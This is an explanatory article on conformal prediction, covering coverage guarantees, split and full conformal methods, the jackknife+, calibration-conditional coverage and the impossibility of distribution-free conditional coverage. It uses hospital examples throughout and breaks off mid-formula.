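# Conformal prediction and the limits of distribution-free coverage guarantees

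## What a conformal prediction set promises

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for expressing how uncertain a prediction is. It works with any predictive model, from a linear regression to a neural network. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. The user doesn't have to assume that the model is correct or know how the data are distributed. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators began developing the method in the late 1990s, and others have since used it in image classification, in drug discovery and to estimate outstanding votes in the 2020 US presidential election. The guarantee is easy to misread, mostly because it is not obvious what the 90% refers to.

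Suppose a hospital has a classifier that uses a patient's record to assign a probability to each of eight possible diagnoses. The doctor would normally see only the most likely diagnosis, but conformal prediction produces a list, which might contain only pneumonia for one patient and pneumonia, bronchitis and pulmonary embolism for another. The hospital wants the list to include the true diagnosis 90% of the time. Its staff set how probable a diagnosis must be to get on the list by using 1,000 earlier patients whose true diagnoses they know and whose records weren't used in training.

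The 90% applies to the whole procedure of drawing 1,000 patients, using them to set the cut-off, drawing one more patient from the same population and making that patient's list of diagnoses. Over many repetitions of this procedure, the list will contain the last patient's true diagnosis at least nine times in ten. This does not mean that the particular list in front of the doctor has a 90% probability of containing the true diagnosis.

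### The terms of the guarantee

The list is a prediction set. Where the answer is a number, such as the length of a hospital stay, the prediction set is usually an interval. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer, and a miss is a case where it does not. The user decides what share of misses to accept; this error rate is α, and the target coverage is 1 − α. For the hospital α is 0.1. With X for the new patient's record, Y for the true diagnosis and C(X) for the prediction set, the guarantee is:

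P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Building the set requires a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a candidate answer fits an input according to the model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) starts with a simple score, one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the candidate. A diagnosis with a probability of 70% has a score of 0.3, and one with a probability of 2% has a score of 0.98. The 1,000 earlier patients are the calibration set, labelled examples that the user keeps out of training and uses only to set a threshold on the score. Every candidate with a score at or below the threshold goes into the prediction set. If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 15%.

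The one remaining assumption is that the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution is the same in every order. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) describes the different orderings of any collection of values as "equally likely". Independent draws from one distribution are the usual example, but exchangeability is slightly weaker than independence. If a hospital draws patients at random from a fixed register without replacement, they are exchangeable even though each draw changes who is left. Patients from last summer and patients from this winter's influenza wave are probably not exchangeable.

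The guarantee requires exchangeability, but it is distribution-free, meaning that it holds for every probability distribution the records and diagnoses could then have. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, adds that it holds for any sample size, whereas the usual guarantees for complex models either hold only as the amount of data grows without bound or depend on strong assumptions about how the data arise.

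The guarantee also holds for a bad model, but the prediction sets can then be useless. Angelopoulos and Bates consider scores that are pure noise, which make the prediction set a random selection of answers, large enough to reach the target coverage. A hospital could even get exactly 90% coverage without a classifier by listing all eight diagnoses for nine in ten patients, chosen at random, and none for the rest. A better model and a better score make the sets smaller, and make them small for easy cases and large for hard ones, but the coverage guarantee ensures neither.

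### Coverage on average and coverage for each patient

What the method guarantees is marginal coverage, that is, coverage averaged over the draw of the calibration set and of the test case. A doctor would rather have conditional coverage, which is coverage at each particular input:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for practically every x

Prediction sets can meet a marginal coverage guarantee even if they are always wrong for one group, provided that group's share of the population is no larger than the allowed error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine that group A makes up 90% of people and group B 10%, and that the sets always contain the true answer for group A and never for group B. Among 1,000 patients, 900 sets would be correct and 100 wrong, so marginal coverage would be 90%, as guaranteed. But a doctor whose patient is in group B would have a set that is certain to be wrong. A less extreme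 difference can also satisfy the guarantee. Coverage of 95% in group A and 45% in group B still averages 90% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%).

Equal coverage in the two groups would fix this defect, but it would not ensure conditional coverage. The lists could be right for 90% of group B overall and still fail for most of its older members, or for those with a rare combination of symptoms. Conditional coverage rules out all such failures, but no method can guarantee it in a useful form without further assumptions.

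The coverage is also an average over possible sets of calibration data. A different 1,000 patients would have produced a slightly different threshold, and so lists with slightly higher or lower coverage. Cherian (2024), in *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, makes both points with the example of a university admissions officer who wants a range for each applicant's final grades. The 90% is an average over both the applicants and the past students the university happened to use for calibration.

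### Other statements of uncertainty

The closest alternative to a conformal prediction set is the classifier's own confidence value. If the classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 92%, that is a claim about this particular patient, which conformal prediction does not offer, but it has no guarantee. It is only an estimate of the probability of the diagnosis given the record, and it can be badly wrong if the model has overfitted its training data. If the estimates were exact, the doctor could add diagnoses to a set, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities reached 90%, and the set would have at least 90% coverage for every patient. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that this procedure fails to deliver that coverage in practice because real estimates are not exact. Conformal prediction computes a score from the same estimates and uses the calibration set to correct them.

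A Bayesian credible interval is also a statement about the case at hand. The statistician starts from a prior distribution and a model of how the data arise, updates both on the observations and reports a range that holds, say, 90% of the resulting probability. If the prior and the model are right, the 90% is valid given everything the statistician has observed, including this patient's record. If they are wrong, the long-run share of correct intervals can be anything. The two approaches can be combined by using the Bayesian's probability density as the score. The sets then keep their coverage even if the model is wrong, and under certain technical conditions they are on average the smallest that reach the target. Shafer and Vovk see this as following the statistician John Tukey's advice to secure validity under a weak assumption first, then try for small sets under stronger ones.

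A confidence interval is for a parameter, a fixed unknown property of the population such as the mean, and not for the next observation. In 1900, students of Emanuel Czuber drew balls from an urn with six numbered balls, putting each ball back, and recorded how often ball 1 came up in every 100 draws. Their first 19 counts have a mean of 16.5. If one assumes a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the population mean runs from about 14.9 to 18.1, and only nine of the 19 counts lie inside it. A prediction interval for the twentieth count has to be much wider. Shafer and Vovk's revised tutorial of 2013 calculates it as about 9.4 to 23.7, using a rule that R. A. Fisher published in 1935. The twentieth count was 16. More data would shrink the confidence interval towards a point, but the prediction interval would stay wide because the counts themselves vary. Unlike conformal prediction,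 Fisher's rule requires a normal distribution.

Conformal prediction sets do, however, resemble confidence intervals in that the 95% describes the procedure, not the particular set it produces. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1937, read the 95% this way, and Shafer and Vovk do the same for prediction. They explain it through betting. Before anyone has seen the data, it is safe to offer odds of 19 to 1 that a 95% prediction set will contain the answer. After seeing the set, the person who made the offer may want to withdraw it. With two possible labels, a set that contains both is certainly right and an empty set is certainly wrong, yet a procedure that is right 95% of the time can produce either.

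Bayesians have long objected that a probability should use all the available information. Shafer and Vovk concede that confidence does not meet this standard but argue that it is still useful. Their case is strongest in the setting they designed the method for, where the user learns each true answer before making the next prediction. Misses are then independent, so over a long run the share of sets that contain the true answer settles near the target.

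### Origins and uptake

The mathematics of conformal prediction is much older than the name. In 1941 the American statistician Samuel Wilks showed how large a sample must be for its lowest and highest values to enclose a desired share of any continuous population with a desired probability. Enclosing 95% of the population with 95% probability takes 93 draws. These tolerance limits do not assume a normal distribution. The interval from the lowest to the highest of 19 exchangeable draws contains a twentieth draw with a probability of at least 90%, because the newest draw is no more likely than any other to be the lowest or highest. For Czuber's counts, that interval runs from 10 to 22. Abraham Wald and Tukey extended the approach during the 1940s. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, described the common version of conformal prediction as Wilks's method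 applied to the scores of the calibration examples.

As a student in Moscow, Vovk worked under Andrey Kolmogorov on what it means for a finite sequence to be random, and the nonconformity score derives from a measure in that theory of how atypical one element of a sequence is. The founding paper, *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998), attaches a degree of confidence to the output of a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary between two classes depends on a small number of training examples, the support vectors. The algorithm adds the new example to the data twice, once under each label. Suppose that the example becomes a support vector under the label "7", and that only 5% of all examples are support vectors. A randomly drawn example would be one only 5% of the time, so "7" is a poor candidate and the other label, "2", gets a confidence of 95%.

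The paper tested this on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, with 800 examples for training and 100 for testing. Predicting whichever label had the higher confidence produced five errors, while the ordinary support vector machine made one. The paper therefore kept the ordinary machine's predictions and used the new procedure only to measure the confidence in each one. Conformal prediction still separates the two tasks in this way.

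The early method was slow because it required refitting the model for each candidate answer to each new case. In *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (2002), Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues gave this inefficiency as their reason for a new design, now known as split conformal prediction. It trains the model once on one part of the data and sets the threshold on another. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* with Vovk and Gammerman. The book, the first on the subject, appeared in 2005.

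For some years, only a fairly small circle of researchers worked on conformal prediction. Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and colleagues then brought it to American statisticians, with papers on prediction sets in 2013, on prediction bands around a regression curve in 2014 and on regression more generally in 2018. Angelopoulos and Bates credit them with introducing the method to thousands of researchers, including themselves. Angelopoulos and Bates first posted their own tutorial in 2021. They wrote it for people who train neural networks and included short Python programs that readers could run on real data. At the end of 2022 they still described the field as small, though growing fast, and knew of early clinical experiments but no real deployment in hospitals. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) reported in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that there was great interest across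 both statistics and machine learning. Cherian writes that an explosion of methods has left most people, himself included, a bit confused about what conformal prediction is. He says most of the research tries to improve either the choice of the score or the estimate of the threshold.

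## How split conformal prediction works and what its proof shows

Split conformal prediction trains a model once and calibrates on separate data. It sorts the calibration scores and uses one of them as the threshold, and the guarantee depends on choosing the right one.

### The algorithm

1. Train a model on one part of the data and choose a score s(x, y), which is large when the answer y fits the input x badly.
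2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration examples with its true answer.
3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new input x, keep every candidate answer y for which s(x, y) ≤ q.

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay, and it knows how long 19 calibration patients stayed. The usual score for a numerical answer is the absolute residual, the distance between the prediction and the truth. The 19 residuals, from smallest to largest, are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.1, 3.8 and 6.5 days. With α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest residual, 3.8 days. If the model predicts a stay of 6 days for a new patient, the prediction set contains every stay from 2.2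 to 9.8 days, which is 6 plus or minus 3.8.

Every patient gets an interval 7.6 days wide, however hard the case is to predict, though other scores let the width vary with the input. The size of the largest residual doesn't affect the threshold, which would still be 3.8 days if the model had been wrong by 65 days for that patient instead of 6.5.

The steps are the same for a classifier. Suppose there are four possible diagnoses and 99 calibration patients, and the score is again one minus the classifier's probability. Now k is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.8, the hospital keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. A patient with probabilities of 85%, 8%, 4% and 3% gets one diagnosis, and a patient with 42%, 31%, 22% and 5% gets three. A more accurate classifier might lower the threshold to 0.6, so that only diagnoses with a probability of at least 40% are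 kept. A patient with 35%, 30%, 20% and 15% would then get an empty set, which is certain to miss the true diagnosis and counts toward the 10% miss rate that the guarantee allows.

The formula uses n + 1 instead of n because the share of misses in the calibration set is only a noisy estimate of the share in the population, and a threshold that just meets the target on the calibration set will on average fall slightly short of it on new examples. With 20 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the formula gives ⌈0.9 × 21⌉ = 19, so the threshold is the 19th smallest score. The 18th smallest would cover 90% of the calibration examples but on average only 18/21, or about 86%, of new ones. If the calibration set is very small, k can exceed n. With eight examples and α = 0.1, k is 9, and the convention is then to return every possible answer. Nine examples are enough for α = 0.1, and smaller error rates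 need more.

### The rank argument

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves the coverage guarantee in four ways. The simplest to follow concerns the rank of the new patient's score.

We rank the new patient's score together with the scores of the 19 calibration patients. The new score is the distance between the model's prediction and the true length of stay, so nobody can compute it yet. The prediction set contains the true length of stay exactly when this score is at or below the threshold, which is the 18th smallest calibration score. We assume that no two of the 20 scores are equal. If the new score is below the threshold, at most 17 calibration scores lie below it, so it is one of the 18 smallest of the 20. If it is above the threshold, at least 18 calibration scores lie below it, so it is one of the two largest. The set therefore contains the true length of stay exactly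 when the new score is one of the 18 smallest. This step uses only counting, so it holds for any 20 different numbers.

Probability comes in with exchangeability. Imagine the 20 scores written on cards and shuffled. If the patients are exchangeable, the new patient's card is equally likely to be any of them, so its score has a probability of 1/20 of holding each rank. The probability that it is among the 18 smallest is 18/20, or exactly 90%. For n calibration examples the same argument gives

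P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof also gives an upper limit on coverage. Rounding up adds less than one to (1 − α)(n + 1), so coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, coverage is 901/1,001, or 90.01%, only slightly above the 90% target.

The upper limit on coverage may not hold if scores can tie. Consider a classifier that gives each of the four diagnoses 25% for every patient. All scores and the threshold are then 0.75, so every set contains all four diagnoses and coverage is 100%. Ties can only raise coverage, so the lower limit still holds. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* corrects the upper limit by adding the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. Breaking ties at random also restores the upper limit, but Angelopoulos and Bates note that most people don't do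 this in practice.

Even without ties, the upper limit applies to coverage, not to the size of the sets. A poor model still produces wide intervals, though no wider than its errors require.

The procedure is also equivalent to a series of hypothesis tests, one for each candidate answer. A candidate's p-value is the share of the n + 1 scores, including its own, that are at least as large as its own. For the patient with a predicted stay of 6 days, a candidate of 12 days has a residual of 6 days. Only one calibration patient had a larger residual, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. A candidate of 9 days has a residual of 3 days and a p-value of 4/20 = 0.20. The prediction set consists of the candidates whose p-value is above α, so it includes 9 days and excludes 12 days. Each test is a permutation test, a standard way to check whether one observation is unusual compared with a group of others.

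### Where exchangeability enters

The proof uses exchangeability in one step, the claim that every rank is equally likely. This step requires the scores to be exchangeable, which they are only if two conditions hold.

The proof requires the new patient to be exchangeable with the calibration patients. Patients from a different hospital or season may tend to have scores that rank near the top. The counting part of the proof would still hold, but the probability of a rank of 18 or less could be anything.

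The other condition is that the user chooses the model and the score without looking at the calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* states this as the requirement that the calibration examples and the new case be exchangeable given the training data. Reusing the training examples for calibration violates it. A model usually fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so their scores are too low, and so is the threshold. A model that memorised every training patient's stay would have 19 residuals of zero and produce intervals of zero width. Trying ten models on the calibration set and keeping the one with the smallest threshold is a milder form of the same mistake.

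The training data don't have to resemble the new cases. The hospital can use a model trained in another country or twenty years ago, as long as it calibrates the model on its own patients. The intervals will probably be wider, but the coverage guarantee is the same.

The proof also doesn't depend on how good the model is. A model that predicts 100 days for every patient would have the same 90% coverage guarantee as the hospital's model. If the second-shortest of the 19 calibration stays was 2 days and all were under 100, the 18th smallest residual would be 98, and every patient would get an interval from 2 to 198 days. So if a hospital measures coverage close to 90%, its patients are probably exchangeable and its code is probably correct, but it still doesn't know whether its model has any predictive ability.

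### Full conformal prediction and the jackknife+

Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for training the model. Full conformal prediction, the original version of the method, uses all n labelled examples for both training and calibration. To decide whether pneumonia belongs in a new patient's set, the user adds the patient to the data with the label "pneumonia", trains the model on all n + 1 examples and computes all n + 1 scores. Pneumonia goes into the set if the new patient's score is one of the k smallest. The user repeats this for every other diagnosis.

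Adding the new patient solves the problem of overfitting, because the model then fits the new patient as closely as the others. When the trial label is the true one, the n + 1 patients are exchangeable, and the rank argument applies as before. The runs with false labels affect the size of the set but not its coverage, which is again at least 1 − α. The result of training must also not depend on the order of the examples. Bian and Barber (2023) point out in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* that training on examples in random order satisfies this condition.

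Full conformal prediction usually gives narrower intervals than the split version, but it often requires too much computation to be practical. With eight diagnoses and 500 new patients, the hospital would have to train 4,000 models instead of one. Numerical answers have in principle infinitely many candidate values, so users try a fine grid of them. Exact shortcuts exist for only a few kinds of model, including linear regression.

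The jackknife+, which Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a compromise for numerical answers. The user trains n models, each without one of the n examples, and records how far each model's prediction for its left-out example is from the true value. For a new patient, each model gives an interval, its prediction plus or minus that distance. With 19 examples and α = 0.1, the final interval runs from the second-lowest of the 19 lower ends to the second-highest of the 19 upper ends.

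This takes n rounds of training, regardless of the number of new patients. But the guarantee is weaker, at 1 − 2α, so a user who aims for 90% coverage can be sure of only 80%. Bian and Barber report that coverage is typically close to 1 − α in practice. It is also provably close if the training algorithm is stable, meaning that removing one example hardly changes the predictions. For large data sets, even n rounds are too many, so a variant named CV+ divides the examples into K groups and leaves out one group at a time, which takes only K rounds. Its guarantee is 1 − 2α − √(2/n), or about 75.5% for 1,000 examples and α = 0.1.

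### Valid sets that inform nobody

A hospital that lists all eight possible diagnoses for a random 90% of its patients, and none for the rest, achieves both marginal and conditional coverage of 90%. The random choice doesn't depend on the patient, so every patient has a 90% chance of getting a list that contains the right diagnosis. Neither kind of coverage therefore shows that a prediction set is informative.

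The problem with this hospital's lists shows in their average size, which is 7.2 diagnoses. Researchers therefore tend to compare conformal methods by both coverage and average size or length, and to prefer methods that give shorter intervals at the same coverage. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that randomisation can also make this comparison misleading.

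They illustrate it with two doctors who estimate recovery times. In past data, 60% of patients recovered within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years", which has 60% coverage. Bob tells a random three quarters of his patients "zero to five years" and the rest that they will recover at once. His coverage is also 60% (0.75 × 80%), but his average interval is 3.75 years long (0.75 × 5), shorter than Alice's. By the usual standard Bob is the better forecaster, although he knows nothing that Alice doesn't and has misled a quarter of his patients.

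The general recipe, which the paper calls the Prejudicial Trick, can be applied to any conformal method. With probability 1 − p, the user returns an interval of zero length or an empty set. Otherwise, the user runs the original method at a stricter error rate, α′ = 1 − (1 − α)/p. Average coverage stays at p(1 − α′) = 1 − α. The average length falls if the stricter error rate increases the interval's length by a smaller proportion than its coverage. Bob's longer interval, for example, covers a third more patients than Alice's but is only a quarter longer.

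A little extra width can add a lot of coverage when the model is misspecified in a way that makes its errors cluster away from zero. In the paper's simulation, the errors cluster around two values, one on either side of the prediction. An interval around the prediction must be very wide to reach either cluster, but widening it slightly more then takes in many more answers. At a target of 80%, returning an empty interval 4% of the time cut the average length from 21.9 to 21.3, while measured coverage rose from 79.2% to 79.9%. Min and colleagues also find the effect on real data sets, and they expect it to be common because real models are usually misspecified. If errors are most frequent near zero and become rarer further out, returning empty intervals makes the average interval longer.

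A gain of 3% is small, and nobody proposes using the trick in practice, but some published methods may contain a version of it by accident. Several methods train a second model to estimate how large the error will be for each input. Training is partly random, so a researcher who trains this second model several times and reports the run with the shortest intervals can show an improvement that does not come from the data.

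Min and colleagues propose measuring how much the interval for the same input varies between runs. This would expose Bob, but not a doctor who picked his unlucky patients by the last digit of their record numbers, since each patient would get the same answer every time. Checking whether the large sets go to the hard cases is more direct, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend it for all conformal methods.

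### The coverage of one calibrated predictor

The hospital will use the same threshold of 3.8 days for every new patient. If the 19 calibration patients happened to be unusually predictable, that threshold is too low, which reduces coverage for all later patients. The 90% guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, but the staff would like to know the coverage they will get with the one they have. This is calibration-conditional coverage, which Bian and Barber call training-conditional and others call sample-conditional.

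A method can have 90% marginal coverage and still fail completely on some data sets. Bian and Barber describe a method whose prediction sets always contain the truth for 90% of possible data sets and never do for the other 10%. Its marginal coverage is 90%, but if many hospitals each used it with their own data, about one in ten would have a predictor that is always wrong.

Split conformal prediction rules this out. Suppose the scores are continuous and the patients are independent draws from one population. The coverage with a given threshold is the share of the population whose scores do not exceed it. One can replace every score by its percentile in the population, and the percentile of a random draw is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. Its distribution is a standard one,

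coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), with l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Neither the model nor the population appears in the formula. The result comes from Vovk's 2012 paper on conditional validity, and Hulsman relates it to Wilks's tolerance limits.

For the hospital's 19 patients, coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. About one calibration set in twelve gives coverage below 80%. With 100 patients the standard deviation is about 3 points, and with 1,000 it is slightly less than 1. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest a calibration set of about 1,000 for most purposes, because coverage is then typically between 88% and 92%. Even at that size, about 48% of calibration sets give coverage below the 90% target.

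The result for coverage given the calibration set requires independence, while exchangeability was enough for average coverage. Suppose a register contains 1,001 patients and the hospital draws 1,000 of them at random for calibration. The remaining patient is exchangeable with the others, so marginal coverage is at least 90%. But the calibration set determines who the remaining patient is, so coverage given that set is either 0% or 100%.

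A user who wants to be reasonably sure of 90%, and not just to have it on average, can raise the threshold. Vovk's 2012 paper gives a simple bound for this. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the share of misses is no more than

α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 1,000 examples, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this means that nine in ten calibration sets give coverage of at least 86.6%. To be 90% sure of at least 90% coverage, the hospital would set the method's error rate to 6.6% and take the 935th smallest score instead of the 901st. This is more cautious than necessary, since the Beta distribution implies that the 913th smallest score is enough.

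The bound is especially loose for small error rates, because the added term does not shrink with α. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) proves a sharper bound, in which the main part of the added term is proportional to √(α(1 − α)/n). At an error rate of 1%, with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.1, Vovk's bound allows a miss rate of up to 4.4%, and Duchi's allows about 2%. The Beta distribution gives 1.4%, so for a single threshold there is little reason to use either bound when the scores are continuous and the data independent. Duchi's purpose is to extend the argument to thresholds that depend on the input, which have no such exact formula. He also shows that the rate is the best possible, since even estimating the coverage of a finished predictor from n examples involves an error of this order.

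The same variation affects any attempt to check the coverage. If the hospital calibrates on 1,000 patients and then counts misses among 1,000 others, both samples add random variation, and the standard deviation of the measured coverage is about 1.3 percentage points. A result of 88% would therefore not be a sign of a problem. Angelopoulos and Bates advise repeating the split many times and suspecting a mistake in the code only if the average coverage is more than a few standard deviations from its expected value.

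Split conformal prediction's guarantee of calibration-conditional coverage doesn't carry over to methods that use all the data for training. Bian and Barber prove that neither full conformal prediction nor the jackknife+ can offer such a guarantee without further assumptions. For any population in which no single input value has positive probability, they construct a training algorithm that comes close to the disastrous case. With n examples, at least a share α − 6√(ln n/n) of data sets lead to almost certain misses. For a million examples and α = 0.1, this lower bound is 7.8%.

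This is a worst-case result that involves an algorithm designed to fail, and at α = 0.1 the bound is below zero, and therefore uninformative, for fewer than about 38,000 examples. But Bian and Barber also ran experiments with unstable training, in which the coverage of these methods varied widely between data sets. CV+ has a stronger guarantee, with calibration-conditional coverage of roughly 1 − 2α if each of its groups is large. But with ten groups of 1,000 examples, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the guaranteed coverage is only about 70%.

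| Method | Rounds of training | Coverage on average, at least | Coverage with one data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | 1 − α | Close to 1 − α or higher, with high probability |
| Full conformal | One per candidate answer and new case | 1 − α | No guarantee |
| Jackknife+ | n | 1 − 2α | No guarantee |
| CV+ | K | 1 − 2α − √(2/n) | Close to 1 − 2α or higher, with high probability, if the groups are large |

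The natural extra assumption is that the training algorithm is stable. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) shows that this is enough to restore the missing guarantee of training-conditional coverage. The user then has to know that the algorithm is stable, whereas split conformal prediction doesn't require the user to know anything about it.

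## Why coverage cannot be guaranteed for each individual input

Calibration-conditional coverage no longer averages over calibration sets, but it still averages over patients. Conditional coverage would hold for each patient individually, but no method can guarantee it for every data distribution unless its prediction sets are too large to be useful.

Marginal and conditional coverage can differ widely even when the answer is equally hard to predict for every input. In *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, Lei and Wasserman (2012) consider an input and an answer that are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. Because the input carries no information about the answer, a sensible 90% interval runs from −1.64 to 1.64 for every input. But the smallest region of input-answer pairs with a probability of 90% is a disc with a radius of about 2.15. Using vertical slices of this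 disc as prediction sets gives 90% marginal coverage, but coverage is 97% at an input of 0, where the slice runs from −2.15 to 2.15, and 56% at an input of 2, where it runs from −0.78 to 0.78. Inputs beyond 2.15 in either direction, about 3% of the total, get an empty set.

### The impossibility result

If a method has conditional coverage of 1 − α for every distribution the data could have, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly, such as a record that includes continuous measurements. "Almost every" means that any exceptions have a total probability of zero. Lei and Wasserman proved the first version of this result. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* adds that, at almost every such input, the prediction set has infinite length for at least a 1 − α share of data sets.

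The proof relies on the fact that finite data cannot rule out unusual behaviour at inputs that do not appear in them. Suppose that a hospital has data on 1,000 patients and a method with 90% conditional coverage. Suppose also that, for each patient in some group, the method's interval for the length of stay is on average no longer than 20 days. Since each exact record has probability zero, one can choose a subgroup that makes up only one in a million of the population. The probability that the 1,000 patients include anyone from this subgroup is less than 0.1%.

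Suppose a second hospital differs from the first only in the tiny group, whose stays there are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 days. The method has conditional coverage for every distribution, so its intervals for this group at the second hospital must cover at least 90% of that range on average, or 900 days. But more than 99.9% of data sets contain nobody from the group and cannot be used to tell the hospitals apart. The group's intervals at the first hospital must therefore average at least 899 days, which contradicts the assumption of 20 days. The same argument works for any range, so the expected length cannot be finite.

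At a hypothetical second hospital, everyone in the tiny group has pulmonary embolism. The method must then include pulmonary embolism in at least 90% of its sets for this group, both there and at the first hospital. The same holds for each of the eight diagnoses, so the expected set size is at least 7.2, which is what the hospital would get by listing all eight for a random 90% of its patients and none for the rest.

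The result limits what a method can guarantee for all populations. At a particular hospital, split conformal intervals may well have close to 90% coverage at every input, for example if the model's errors follow the same distribution for every patient. But the hospital cannot confirm this from its data without some assumption about how alike patients with similar records are.

### Coverage in every large subgroup

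Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, consider a weaker requirement. Their example is a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug is likely to lower their blood pressure. The doctor might accept poor predictions for some rare kinds of patient, but not for a large group such as everyone under 25. The paper therefore asks for coverage of at least 1 − α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population:

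P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α for every set of inputs G with P(X ∈ G) ≥ δ

With δ = 1 this is marginal coverage, and as δ approaches zero it becomes conditional coverage.

There is a simple way to meet the requirement, which is Lemma 1 of the paper. The user lowers the overall error rate from α to αδ. Even if every miss then falls in the same subgroup, the subgroup's miss rate is

P(miss | X ∈ G) = P(miss and X ∈ G) / P(X ∈ G) ≤ αδ/δ = α.

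With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the doctor needs 99.5% marginal coverage. If the remaining 0.5% of misses all fall on one tenth of the patients, 5% of that tenth get a wrong interval, which is the most that α allows. With 1,000 calibration patients, the threshold becomes the 996th smallest score instead of the 951st.

This solution widens the intervals for every patient without identifying which patients need wider ones. Theorem 2 of the paper shows that if no single input value has positive probability, no method can do essentially better by widening the intervals only where necessary.

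The main step of the proof extends the guarantee from groups defined by their inputs to groups defined by inputs and answers together. One such group is the tenth of patients whose response to the drug was the most surprising given their records. Suppose a register contains a billion patients, all with different records, and exactly one tenth of them are these surprising patients. Because no two records are the same, a list of records is enough to pick them out, so they count as a group defined by inputs. The guarantee holds for every distribution, including random draws from this register, so at least 95% of the intervals for the surprising patients must be correct. The probability that a thousand draws from the register contain the same patient twice is less than 0.1%, so the draws are almost indistinguishable from a thousand draws from the real population. The difference disappears as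 the register grows.

Suppose that a fixed set of intervals misses 2% of patients. Those patients and another 8% form a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and one in five of the group's intervals is wrong. To keep the miss rate at or below 5% in every group of this size, the overall miss rate must be at most 0.5%, which means overall coverage of at least 99.5%.

The theorem also allows for sets that vary at random. Let L(p) be the shortest average length with which someone who knew the distribution could achieve marginal coverage p. Any method that meets the subgroup requirement then satisfies

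average length ≥ the minimum over c between 0 and 1 of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ).

At c = 1, the expression equals L(1 − αδ), the best possible length for the simple solution. Smaller values of c correspond to a method that gives randomly chosen patients an empty set and the rest a wider interval. With c = 0.5, for example, about 97.4% of patients would get an interval with 99.75% coverage, and the others would get an empty set.

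How much the requirement widens the interval depends on how common extreme answers are. If the errors are normal, the half-width grows from 1.96 to 2.81 standard deviations, or 43%. Under a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean, the half-width grows from about 12.7 to about 127 times the scale of the errors. In both cases the minimum is at c = 1, so random empty sets would not shorten the intervals.

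| Smallest protected group (δ) | Marginal coverage needed for α = 0.05 | Half-width, normal errors | Half-width, Cauchy errors | Smallest calibration set that gives finite intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 1.96 | 12.7 | 19 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 2.81 | 127 | 199 |
| 1% | 99.95% | 3.48 | 1,273 | 1,999 |
| 0.1% | 99.995% | 4.06 | 12,732 | 19,999 |

Barber and colleagues reject the simple solution because its intervals are generally extremely wide. This is true for Cauchy errors. With normal errors, guaranteeing coverage for every group that makes up at least 0.1% of the population only about doubles the width, but it requires some 20,000 calibration patients. A hospital with that much data might accept the wider intervals, but it would not know in advance how wide they would be.

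### What escapes the theorem

Both impossibility results assume that exact inputs do not recur. If a record contained only the patient's sex and one of five age bands, the hospital could calibrate separately for each of the ten possible inputs. As *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* points out, this gives conditional coverage, and the intervals can be narrow once there are many examples of each input. But a record with twenty yes-or-no entries has about a million possible inputs. At α = 0.1, each needs at least nine calibration patients, so the hospital would need more than nine million.

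Another way out is to assume that the distribution of answers changes smoothly with the input. Lei and Wasserman divide the inputs into small cells and guarantee coverage within each cell, which requires no smoothness. As the data grow, they make the cells smaller, and under the smoothness assumption coverage at each input approaches the target. This takes a great deal of data if there are many inputs. For d numerical inputs, the intervals approach the ideal ones at a rate of at best

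(log n / n)^(1/(d + 2 + 1/β)),

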